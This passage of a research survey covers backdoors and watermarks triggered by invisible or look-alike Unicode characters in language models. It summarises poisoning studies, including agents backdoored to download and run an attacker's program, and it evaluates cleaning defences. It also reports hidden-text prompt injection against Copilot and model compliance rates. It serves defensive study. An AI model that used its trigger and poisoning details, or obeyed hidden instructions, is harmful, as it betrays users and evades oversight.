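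The random choices make a statistical test possible. A model that has never seen the documents has no reason to prefer the published version to any other version that the same procedure could have produced. The publisher therefore measures the model's loss on the published version and on many random ones:

p = share of random versions with a lower loss than the published version

Z = (loss on published version − mean loss on random versions) / standard deviation of the random losses

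If the random versions have a mean loss of 6.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the published version has a loss of 5.80, then Z is −4, which Wei and colleagues consider strong enough for most purposes. A Z of −2 corresponds to a false detection rate of about 5%. All the versions have the same wording, so memorizing the wording alone cannot produce a difference. The publisher needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services restrict.

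### What makes a watermark stronger

In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens from the Pile. They trained each model for one pass over the data, which took half an hour on one graphics card, and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they tested a visible watermark, a random sequence of characters at the end of each document.

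Marking more documents made the watermarks easier to detect, but for random sequences, marking more than 200 helped little. The word-level look-alikes were stronger than the global ones and about as strong as a random sequence of 20 characters. The look-alike test averages the loss over up to 512 tokens, so this result is modest, and a single altered word probably has a much smaller effect.

Another test supports the idea that models learn rare tokens more easily. The researchers built 20-token watermarks from different parts of GPT-2's vocabulary and put them in 256 documents. Watermarks made of rarer tokens were easier to detect, perhaps because each occurrence causes a larger adjustment to the model during training.

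Look-alike watermarks also interfere with one another. When several publishers marked their own collections independently, all their watermarks became weaker, while random sequences were barely affected. This happens because a word has few look-alike versions. A word with two replaceable letters, for example, has four. If ten other publishers each choose one of the four at random, the probability that none of them uses a particular version is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. The model has then been trained on nearly every version, so its loss also falls on randomly chosen versions.

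Interference would also affect attackers. If many websites adopted such watermarks, words with look-alike letters would become common in clean text, and an attacker would need more poisoned documents to give one of those words a different meaning.

To study scale, the researchers held the number of marked documents at 256 while increasing the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens and the model to 410 million parameters. More data weakened the watermark in the small model. In the larger model, the loss on a random-sequence watermark hardly changed as the data grew. The watermark also remained strong when the model and data both grew about sixfold. Look-alike watermarks followed the same trends but were generally weaker.

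### Hashes in BLOOM-176B

Wei and colleagues could not afford to train a very large model, so they looked for natural watermarks in BLOOM-176B, an existing open model with 176 billion parameters. Anyone can search its training corpus of 341 billion tokens, which includes hashes that people had pasted into questions and answers on StackExchange. Because a hash is an almost random string of digits and letters, the researchers could compare the model's loss on a real hash with its loss on random strings of the same length.

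They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Longer hashes sometimes needed fewer occurrences, and one with 128 characters reached a Z-score below −10 with 12. Two others occurred many times but had weak scores because most of their occurrences were in the same document. An attacker would likewise gain less from repeating a trigger on one page than from spreading it over many pages.

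These figures do not apply directly to look-alike letters. Hashes contain only ordinary characters, and the model had to memorize at least 32 of them per hash. BLOOM-176B also had only about two training tokens per parameter, which favours memorization. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on the same corpus memorized only the most frequent hashes.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the watermarks survive data cleaning, because Wei and colleagues inserted them into text from the Pile, which its developers had already cleaned. They argue that, given the size of pretraining datasets, it is reasonable to assume further preprocessing will leave a random sequence intact, and note that backdoor research makes similar assumptions. They also acknowledge that a developer could remove either kind of watermark. The published pipelines mostly support the assumption for look-alikes,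 since none of those examined in the previous section removes the Cyrillic а.

### Remembering altered text and responding to it

A model can memorize altered text without behaving differently when that text appears in a prompt. The watermark test adds up very small effects. If the loss on the published version is 0.1 lower per token, the model assigns each token a probability about 10% higher, for example 1.1% instead of 1.0%. If the losses on the random versions have a standard deviation of only 0.02, this gives a Z of −5, but nobody reading the model's output would notice the difference.

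A backdoor requires a far larger change than a watermark does. To raise the probability of the attacker's output from 1 in 10,000 to 50%, the trigger has to lower the loss on that output by ln(5,000), or about 8.5. The trigger must also work in prompts the model has never seen, whereas the watermark test uses the documents the model trained on. The backdoor then has to survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether even a watermark does.

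Their look-alike experiment shows that a generative model can distinguish look-alike versions of a text after seeing a few hundred marked documents in pretraining. This ability is one necessary condition for a backdoor.

### About 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to change a model's behaviour. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for efficient training, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and received either half or twice the recommended amount.

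Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic gives the trigger as the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. A model that learns the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger. To test for this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger on 300 passages. An increase of more than 50 means the text is visibly degraded.

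The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model should have been much harder to attack if the poison rate determined success.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed pretraining of the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after three invented Latin words. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) similarly notes that in earlier fine-tuning research, a small number of poisoned examples, often less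 than 1% of the data, frequently determines success.

The Pythia experiment also measured false activation, using triggers that resembled the real one. Poisoning at first made the model respond to some of them. Further training on clean text nearly eliminated these false activations, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. Clean training might reduce false activation even more for a look-alike trigger, because the string most similar to it is the same word in ordinary letters, which is common in clean text.

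### When the count would apply to an invisible trigger

The near-constant count fits the earlier formula for the poisoned share, k / (k + m), where m is the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. If clean text never contains the trigger, m stays at zero however large the dataset is. Otherwise, m grows with the dataset. The table gives the poisoned share for 250 poisoned documents, assuming an average of 500 tokens per document.

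| Clean documents with the trigger | 600M model (24 million documents) | 13B model (520 million documents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 91% | 32% |

An invisible trigger would therefore have to be extremely rare for 250 documents to be enough at every model size. A single zero-width space probably isn't rare enough, since web pages use it to mark line breaks, but a fixed sequence of several different invisible characters could be.

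Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that contradicting examples weaken a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, they fine-tuned models to respond to input length. When the trigger was one exact length, 100 clean examples of that length reduced the success rate from about 97% to 78%, while 20 left it at 97%.

At least three other conditions would have to hold:

- The characters survive the pipeline. If only 40% of the poisoned pages keep them, the attacker has to plant 625 pages to get 250 usable ones.
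- The tokenizer represents the trigger consistently. "SUDO" in brackets stands apart from the surrounding text, while an invisible character inside a word can also change how the tokenizer splits that word. An attacker could reduce this problem by always using the same word or by putting the characters between words.
- The attacker wants a simple behaviour. Gibberish is easy to learn, and Anthropic cautions that the count may not hold for more complex behaviours or for models larger than those tested.

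The backdoor would also have to survive later training to be useful against a finished assistant, but Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not.

### A follow-up with an unusual Unicode character

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up that tests a more harmful behaviour and comes closer to a character-level trigger. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for all three later training stages.

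One trigger is a run of half-width full stops (U+FF61), a character from East Asian typesetting. It is visible and not a look-alike, but it is as rare in English text as invisible and look-alike characters are. The other trigger is any file path that contains the name "anthropic". The most effective poisoned documents resembled ordinary technical writing and stated that the trigger calls for the command. Documents that showed an agent carrying out the attack were much less effective.

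Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command. The table gives the results after all the later training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Model size | File path | Unusual characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

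Allowing 32 attempts can make the attack look more reliable than it would be in a single attempt. A 10.5% success rate across all 32 could mean a per-attempt rate as low as 0.35%, if every prompt is equally vulnerable, or as high as 10.5%, if the attack always works on some prompts and never on the rest.

The effect comes from the backdoor. Unpoisoned models never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the same tasks without the unusual characters.

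The difference between the two columns doesn't show that unusual characters make worse triggers, because the tests differed in other ways. The file path was part of the user's own request, while the unusual characters were in an unrelated passage, such as a log or chat message, attached to the task. Unlike a row of full stops, a path also has a meaning, which a document can connect with installing a program.

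The near-constant count of 250 poisoned documents doesn't hold for this attack. A poison rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents here. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the largest model wrote the command for 1.4% of prompts, or about 14 out of 1,000. In a run with 50,000 poisoned documents, the rate was only 0.8%, so chance strongly affects these low figures. Making a model write the command is much harder than making it write gibberish, and the backdoor also has to survive the later training.

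### Which triggers current evaluations use

Wen and colleagues mention invisible characters as an earlier way of hiding a trigger, but describe rare or unusual tokens as the common approach. Other work from 2025 and 2026 fits this description:

| Study | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues (2025) | A word in angle brackets; three invented Latin words |
| *Lethe* (2025) | Rare tokens, combinations of tokens, writing style, topics |
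| Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) | A word between vertical bars; a stated year |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) | An invented word, a string of random letters, writing style, sentence structure |
| Wen and colleagues (2026) | Input length, alone or combined with the letters "cf" |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | Visible but unusual Unicode characters; file paths |

None of these studies appears to test a look-alike letter or an invisible character. The strings of random letters are the closest to misspellings, but they don't look like typing errors. A defence that works against all the triggers in the table could still fail against a character-level one, for example if it relies on a person recognizing the trigger.

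There is very little direct evidence on large generative models. For look-alikes, it comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested whether models with at most 410 million parameters memorized watermarks made with these characters. For invisible characters, it comes from WASA, whose models have up to 7 billion parameters but write the characters instead of responding to them. Neither experiment tests whether such a character in a prompt changes the model's answer.

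Researchers could fill this gap by repeating the smallest of Souly and colleagues' training runs, which used a 600-million-parameter model, and replacing the visible trigger with a fixed sequence of invisible characters or a word containing a look-alike character. They would also need an unpoisoned model for comparison.

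## Tests of Unicode normalization and input cleaning

Input cleaning deletes or replaces characters in text before tokenization. A developer can clean text without knowing which trigger an attacker chose, or whether there is one. The developer can clean the training data, the inputs to the finished model, or both. Some tokenizers and corpus pipelines include a cleaning step, but many let look-alike and invisible characters through.

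### What each operation changes

The table applies five common operations to four characters and to the misspelling "actnig".

| Operation | Wide ａ | Cyrillic а | Zero-width space | Tag character | "actnig" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKC | Becomes a | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKC_Casefold | Becomes a | Unchanged | Deleted | Deleted | Unchanged |
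| Deleting format characters (category Cf) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deleted | Deleted | Unchanged |
| Confusables mapping (skeleton) | Becomes a | Becomes a | Deleted | Deleted | Unchanged |

The Unicode Consortium designed the NFKC_Casefold mapping for comparing identifiers, such as user names, without regard to capital letters. It combines NFKC with case folding (mostly lowercasing) and deletes "default ignorable" characters, which software should display as nothing if it doesn't support them.

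Deleting format characters (category Cf) and deleting default ignorable characters both remove the zero-width space and the tag character, but the two sets differ. Variation selectors are default ignorable but belong to category Mn, so a program that deletes only Cf characters keeps them. The same program deletes the Arabic number sign, which is in Cf but is visible and needed by readers.

None of the five operations removes the 31 ASCII control characters that Chen and colleagues used as triggers alongside their zero-width ones. Control characters are in category Cc and are not default ignorable. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), all four normalization forms leave ASCII text unchanged. A developer has to delete the control characters separately, while keeping tabs and line breaks. The misspelling "Actnig" is also all ASCII, so only a tool that checks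 spelling can correct it.

### Why NFKC keeps the Cyrillic а

Unicode lists replacements, called decompositions, for some of its characters. NFKC replaces each character that has a decomposition, puts any accents in a standard order and recombines letters with their accents. It changes the wide ａ to the Latin a but leaves the Cyrillic а as it is, because the Cyrillic letter has no decomposition.

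The Unicode Consortium assigns decompositions to characters it considers versions of the same underlying character, even if they look different. NFKC therefore turns a circled 1 into an ordinary 1 and the single character ¼ into three characters. It also merges some look-alikes, such as the Kelvin sign, which becomes the letter K even under NFC. But NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because it belongs to another alphabet, and replacing such letters with Latin ones would damage Cyrillic text. For example, the Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B but represents the sound "v", and its lowercase form is в. If a program replaced В with the Latin letter and then lowercased the text, it would produce "b" instead of "в".

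This will not change in a later version of Unicode, because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that text made up of assigned characters will always normalize to the same result. The guarantee lets programs rely on text they normalized years ago.

### Skeletons are for comparing strings

The confusables table does link the Cyrillic а to the Latin a. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes how to use the table to compute a "skeleton" of a string:

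1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Delete all default ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or characters that represent its shape in the table.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. "Acting" has the same skeleton whether its first letter is Latin or Cyrillic and whether or not it contains a zero-width space. For text with right-to-left letters, the program must put the characters in the order they appear on screen before computing their skeleton.

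A skeleton is usually a poor replacement for the text itself, because the table also changes ordinary characters. It maps the digit 1 to a lower-case L and "m" to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", and a reader can't tell from the skeleton which word the writer used. If A is confusable with B and B with C, the method also treats A and C as confusable, even when a reader could tell them apart.

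The Unicode Consortium compares skeletons to hash codes. Skeletons are not intended for display, and the table used to compute them changes between versions, so a program must recompute stored skeletons when it updates the table. A company that trained a model on skeletons would have to keep the same version of the table for as long as it used the model.

The confusables table and NFKC can also disagree. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo describes the table as a tool for detection, not normalization. For example, NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into "s", while the table turns it into "f", which it resembles. A program that applies both gets a different letter depending on which it applies first.

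Computing skeletons on a temporary copy of the text is safer. If a word isn't in the dictionary but has the same skeleton as a dictionary word, the program can flag the word or replace it with the dictionary word. After a replacement, the stored text contains "acting" in Latin letters, not its skeleton.

### Cleaning in training, in use, in both or in neither

The effect of a perfect cleaning step, one that removes the trigger completely, depends on where the developer applies it:

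| Cleaned in training | Cleaned in use | Effect on the backdoor | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model learns it, and the trigger activates it | The whole attack |
| Yes | No | The model never learns it | Wrong labels, and altered inputs that may confuse the model |
| No | Yes | The model learns it, but cleaned inputs cannot activate it | A backdoor in the weights |
| Yes | Yes | The model never learns it | Wrong labels |

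Cleaning the training data removes the trigger but not the attacker's label. In the invented dataset of 10,000 film reviews, 300 negative reviews with a positive label would remain. These mislabeled reviews, 6% of the truly negative ones, would probably make the model less confident without changing many predictions. But if the attacker added an altered copy of every review, as Chen and colleagues did, the contradictory labels left after cleaning could ruin the classifier.

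The developer can avoid this by discarding suspicious examples instead of repairing them. To find them, the developer compares each review before and after cleaning and lists those that changed. Suppose the list contains the 300 poisoned reviews and 200 innocent ones, and half of the innocent ones are positive. Then 400 of the 500 reviews, or 80%, are labelled positive, compared with 53% of the whole dataset. This difference would suggest an attack even to someone who can't see the altered characters. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so repairing the text is enough.

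Cleaning inputs only at inference time leaves the backdoor in the model's weights. The trigger can still reach the model through any input that bypasses the cleaning step, such as an uploaded file, a retrieved web page, or the output of another program. Another product built on the same weights may have no cleaning step.

The cleaning step should process the complete, decoded prompt just before the tokenizer does. Web pages and data files can store a character as a code written in ordinary letters and digits. If the system decodes these codes after cleaning, an invisible character can appear in text that has already passed the check. The Unicode Consortium also warns that joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string, because an accent at the start of the second may combine with the last letter of the first.

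Cleaning both the training data and the prompt can still fail if the program replaces a character with something distinctive. If it turns a zero-width space into an ordinary space, "acting" becomes "act ing" in both the poisoned examples and the attacker's prompt. The model can learn that split as a trigger, whereas deleting the character would restore "acting" and remove the pattern.

### A test of all four combinations

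Most tests of cleaning use unpoisoned models. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) is an exception. It altered prompts before they reached backdoored image generators, which stopped several published attacks with little loss of image quality. This is direct evidence for cleaning prompts at inference time, but the paper doesn't cover text models or the cleaning of training data.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested all four combinations on a detector that distinguishes AI-written from human text. The attacker alters the characters of an AI-written text so that the detector classifies it as human, without using a backdoor. The detector is based on DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model, and they trained it on about 1.55 million English texts, half human and half AI-written.

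Their cleaning program replaces look-alike characters using a hand-picked table, turns typographic quotation marks, dashes and fractions into ASCII, removes accents, deletes all format characters, and shortens runs of spaces. They measured the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human texts. The test set, from the public benchmark RAID, has 672,000 texts whose labels the researchers never saw.

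| Cleaned in training | Cleaned in use | Caught, unaltered texts | Caught, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Yes | No | 95.28% | 79.48% |
| No | Yes | 96.98% | 96.57% |
| Yes | Yes | 95.44% | 94.52% |

Cleaning only the training data gave by far the worst result. Most of the difference came from two of RAID's twelve categories, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. The detector trained on cleaned text but run on uncleaned text caught 11.05% of texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. It also flags 1% of human texts, so its result on zero-width spaces is no better than guessing. Without cleaning at either stage, the figures were 85.78% and 73.80%.

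The training data explains this difference. RAID includes altered copies of its texts, and a detector trained on the raw data learns to recognize them as AI-written. Cleaning turns these copies back into the originals, and deduplication then removes them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 rows to 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%. The detector trained on cleaned data was therefore trained on no altered characters and on less data, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

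The improvement reported in the abstract, from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, reflects a change of detector as well as input cleaning. The low figures come from a detector trained on cleaned text, and the high figure comes from one trained on raw text. Cleaning the inputs alone raised the overall rate by 15.04 percentage points for the detector trained on cleaned text and by 2.79 points for the one trained on raw text.

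Mady and colleagues conclude that the best combination is training on raw text and cleaning only in use. It beat cleaning at both stages by 2.05 points, but they trained each version only once. When they trained one configuration three times with different random starting values, the results varied by 10.68 points. The comparisons are somewhat more reliable than this variation suggests, because all the versions used the same starting values. Even so, the evidence that cleaning only the training data is harmful is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the other combinations.

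Cleaning the inputs made no measurable difference on two other English benchmarks, which contain no altered characters. The researchers found the same weakness to look-alike characters and zero-width spaces in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses a different tokenizer and was not itself trained on labelled texts.

They report that the DeBERTa, BERT and RoBERTa tokenizers all split words containing look-alike characters into smaller pieces instead of producing unknown tokens. For BERT, at least with the look-alikes in this benchmark, this conflicts with Li, Liu and colleagues' explanation of their backdoor, which relies on [UNK].

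### Applying the result to poisoned data

The recommendation to train on raw text depends on the altered examples having correct labels, as they do in RAID. In a poisoned dataset, the altered examples have the attacker's labels, and training on them installs a backdoor. Cleaning the inputs would then hide the backdoor without removing it.

A developer who doesn't trust the data could combine both approaches. They would first clean the data and discard suspicious examples, then alter some of the remaining texts, keep the correct labels, and train on both versions. The model would learn that altered characters don't change the answer. These examples would also weaken a trigger that the cleaning had missed. If 300 poisoned reviews remained and the developer added 1,000 correctly labelled negative reviews with the same pattern, the poisoned share of reviews with that pattern would fall to 300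 / 1,300, or about 23%. This only works if the developer's alterations resemble the attacker's, and Mady and colleagues did not test it.

Their worst result also matters to a developer who has kept a backdoor out. If a toxic-comment filter has never encountered a zero-width space, adding several to an insult may get it past the filter. Without a backdoor, the attacker loses control over the exact output, but that may not matter when the filter has only two possible outputs. Developers who clean their training data therefore have more reason to clean inputs when the model is in use.

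### Reading the text from its image

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more general defence in *Bad Characters*, which draws the text as an image and then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into characters. Invisible characters do not appear in the image, and characters that an attacker has reordered appear in the order a person would read them. An OCR program that recognizes only Latin letters turns the Cyrillic а into a Latin one. The model therefore receives roughly what a person would see, and the developer does not have to list every dangerous character.

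Boucher and colleagues proposed rendering text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR) to defend unpoisoned models against perturbed inputs. This should also work against a backdoor triggered by invisible characters, because they would not appear in the image. However, an accurate OCR program would reproduce a misspelling, because it is visible.

Converting text to an image and reading it back with OCR reduces accuracy on ordinary text because OCR programs make mistakes. A program that recognizes 99.5% of characters correctly would misread 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5%, of five-letter words, which is about 12 words in a 500-word review. Processing every input this way also takes time. A multilingual OCR program can't distinguish a Latin "a" from a Cyrillic one by shape alone, so it has to infer the script from the surrounding letters.

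In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) later attacked models that read text as images. They added combining accents, small marks that Unicode can attach to any letter. The marks changed the image slightly, and a search program chose ones that caused the model to make mistakes but left the text understandable to people. The attack worked on commercial models from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google. These were again perturbations, but a small mark that an OCR program consistently misreads could also serve as a trigger. Deleting combining accents before drawing the text would prevent this, but it would also remove them from languages that need them.

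The OCR program could also have a backdoor of its own, like the one Conti and colleagues built, and insert the invisible characters it was supposed to remove.

### Spelling correction

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a spelling corrector in front of a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Without the corrector, an attacker who could change one well-chosen character per review lowered the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The corrector raised accuracy under attack to 75%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

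The corrector represents a word by its first letter, its last letter, and the letters in between in no particular order. "Acting" and "actnig" are both represented as a first letter "a", a last letter "g", and the letters c, t, i and n. The corrector therefore gives the same output for both in the same sentence, so a trigger that consists only of this swap cannot pass through it.

Other misspellings change the representation, and the corrector may not recognize the word. The researchers tested three ways to handle unrecognized words: leaving them unchanged, replacing them with a neutral word, or passing them to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary. Leaving them unchanged is the riskiest choice against a backdoor, because a rare misspelling reaches the model intact. Replacing the word with a neutral one removes the trigger but also removes unfamiliar names.

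Pruthi and colleagues found that better spelling correction did not always make the classifier more robust. Robustness also depended on what they call the corrector's sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by editing a word. A corrector that is usually right but whose rare mistakes all differ gives the attacker more choices.

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) grouped words with their likely typos and gave the model the same code for every member of a group. Across six language tasks, BERT with these codes averaged 71.3% accuracy against every typo in a defined family. A system with a typo corrector averaged only 35.3% against a simpler attack. However, the codes prevent the model from distinguishing between different words in the same group.

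Newer language models may need such correction less, since noisy English text lowered their accuracy only moderately in tests by Altıntaş and colleagues. But they did not choose the errors in that text to mislead a particular model, so their results aren't comparable with those of Pruthi and colleagues.

None of these spelling experiments involved a backdoor. Their accuracy figures don't show how often a corrector would remove a trigger, because a backdoor attacker chooses one pattern in advance and can test it against public spell checkers. An attacker could also exploit a corrector that always makes the same mistake. If the corrector changed a certain misspelling to an odd but valid word during both training and use, that word would become the trigger.

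### What cleaning damages

Cleaning inputs does little harm on the English benchmarks, but some characters that English rarely needs change the meaning of words in other languages. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" when it contains a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" when it doesn't. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without the same character. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner to display its first syllable acceptably.

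Deleting zero-width spaces in languages such as Thai and Khmer removes information about where words end, which may change how the tokenizer divides the text.

Deleting format characters also removes information from emoji. Without its joiners, a family emoji becomes a row of separate people. The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by tag characters, so deleting the tags leaves only the black flag. Other format characters mark notes attached to a piece of text, such as a pronunciation guide. The Unicode Consortium warns that deleting only the markers can make the text unreadable or reverse its meaning, because the notes remain in the middle of the sentence.

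Removing accents affects far more languages. In Vietnamese, "ma" (ghost), "má" (cheek) and "mạ" (rice seedling) would all become "ma". Unicode also decomposes the Russian й into a letter and an accent, so "мой" (the singular "my") would become "мои" (the plural). Many vowel signs in Indian scripts are nonspacing marks, so a program that deletes all such marks would change the Hindi word "कुल" (total) to "कल" (yesterday or tomorrow).

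NFKC can change a mathematical value without any sign of an error. It turns 1¼ into 11⁄4, which reads as 2.75. It also turns the script letter ℋ, which physicists use for a Hamiltonian, into an ordinary H, which may stand for something else in the same formula. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD must not be "blindly applied to arbitrary text".

Most program code consists of ASCII characters, which normalization does not change. The other cleaning steps are riskier. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block it belongs to, so collapsing runs of spaces can break the program. Replacing curly quotation marks inside a string with straight ones can end the string too early. A coding assistant may also fail to open a file after cleaning its name, because some systems treat the composed and separated forms of "é" as different names.

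### Rules that depend on the script

Rules that consider the neighbouring characters can avoid much of this damage. The Unicode Consortium defines three contexts in which an identifier may contain a joiner:

- a zero-width non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian
- a zero-width non-joiner within a cluster of consonants, after a virama (a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel in Indian scripts)
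- a zero-width joiner after a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign follows

A joiner between "act" and "ing" meets none of these conditions, so the program can delete it. The check takes little time because joiners are rare. The rules are for identifiers, so a program that cleans ordinary text also has to allow the joiners in emoji. The rules also let through many joiners in Tamil that make no visible difference, although Tamil needs a joiner in only one case.

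For look-alikes, a program can check whether all the characters in a word can belong to the same script. It lists the possible scripts for each character and takes the intersection:

scripts of a word = scripts of character 1 ∩ scripts of character 2 ∩ …

The word "аcting" with a Cyrillic а mixes scripts because no single script contains all its letters. Digits and most punctuation are compatible with every script. The Unicode Consortium treats the usual combination of Japanese scripts as one writing system, so an ordinary Japanese word does not count as mixed. The program can then replace the Cyrillic letter in "аcting" and leave a Russian word unchanged.

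Checking each word separately for mixed scripts allows a Russian sentence to contain an English name. Some legitimate words still fail, and normalization can cause more to fail. The micro sign in "µm" (micrometre) is compatible with every script, but NFKC turns it into the Greek letter mu, so the unit then appears to mix Greek and Latin. The program should therefore check scripts before applying NFKC, or make an exception for units.

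The following rules apply the same approach to the characters discussed here. The last column lists triggers that would still get through.

| Character | Where to keep it | Remaining triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | In the contexts defined for joiners | Unnecessary ones in Tamil |
| Zero-width joiner | In the contexts defined for joiners, and in recognized emoji | Rare emoji |
| Zero-width space | Between letters of scripts that use it, such as Thai and Khmer | Unusual word divisions in those scripts |
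| Tag characters | In the flags of England, Scotland and Wales | The flags themselves |
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | In words written entirely in that script | Whole words made of look-alikes |
| Accents | Everywhere, after NFC | Unusual accented letters, such as "õ" in an English word |

A word made entirely of look-alikes is the hardest case. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope" written in Cyrillic letters as "ѕсоре", which passes the script check. Comparing skeletons with an English dictionary would catch it, but would also flag many genuine words, such as the Russian "сор" (litter), which has the same skeleton as the English "cop". The surrounding text is usually enough to decide, since a single Cyrillic word that looks like an English one is suspicious in an English film review but not in a Russian one. A short prompt or a list of names may provide too little context,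 and flagging the word for a person to check is then safer than replacing it automatically.

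## Invisible and look-alike characters observed in use

No public report seems to confirm a backdoor with a character-level trigger in a deployed language model. Researchers built all the known examples for their own experiments.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because backdoored models are hard to detect (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built does not work on proprietary models.

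Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor in a finished model by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the company has not observed attackers using this technique, called Lazarus. Microsoft's statement covers only Lazarus, and the trigger in the published example is a change of date. Microsoft also warns that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the original ones, but customers of a commercial model usually have neither set.

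A character-level attack would need its characters to circulate in real text and deployed systems to pass them on to the model. The available field evidence is about these two conditions.

### Hidden text in prompts

In August 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that tag characters could carry hidden instructions into Microsoft Copilot and make it leak data through hidden links. At least one deployed assistant was therefore passing these characters to its model.

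*Reverse CAPTCHA*, by the independent researcher Marcus Graves, cites Rehberger's work and measures how often models follow such text. In each of 30 trivia questions, Graves used either zero-width characters or tag characters to hide an instruction to give a different answer. He counted a model as complying if its output contained the hidden answer and not the correct answer to the visible question.

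Graves tested five models through the companies' APIs, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. The prompts contained either no hint, a mention that certain code points carried a hidden instruction, or complete decoding rules. The table gives the share of outputs that complied. The last two columns combine the tests with and without the tool.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
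|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The tool made the largest difference because it let a model write a short program to decode the text. GPT-5.2 complied almost only when the text used zero-width characters and the tool was available, and it did so in 69% to 70% of those tests when the prompt contained hints. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4 complied every time when the text used tag characters.

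Claude Haiku 4.5 followed zero-width text slightly more often than tag text, an exception to the paper's general pattern that only OpenAI's models do better with zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the providers' tokenizers or training data explain the difference but did not test this. GPT-5.2's result for tag characters is ambiguous because the model may be unable to decode them, or OpenAI may remove them before they reach it.

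The high rates depend on the hints. With neither hints nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, and with the tool but no hints, the rates were between 0% and 11%. These lower rates apply to an attacker who can hide text in a web page or email but can't add decoding rules to the prompt.

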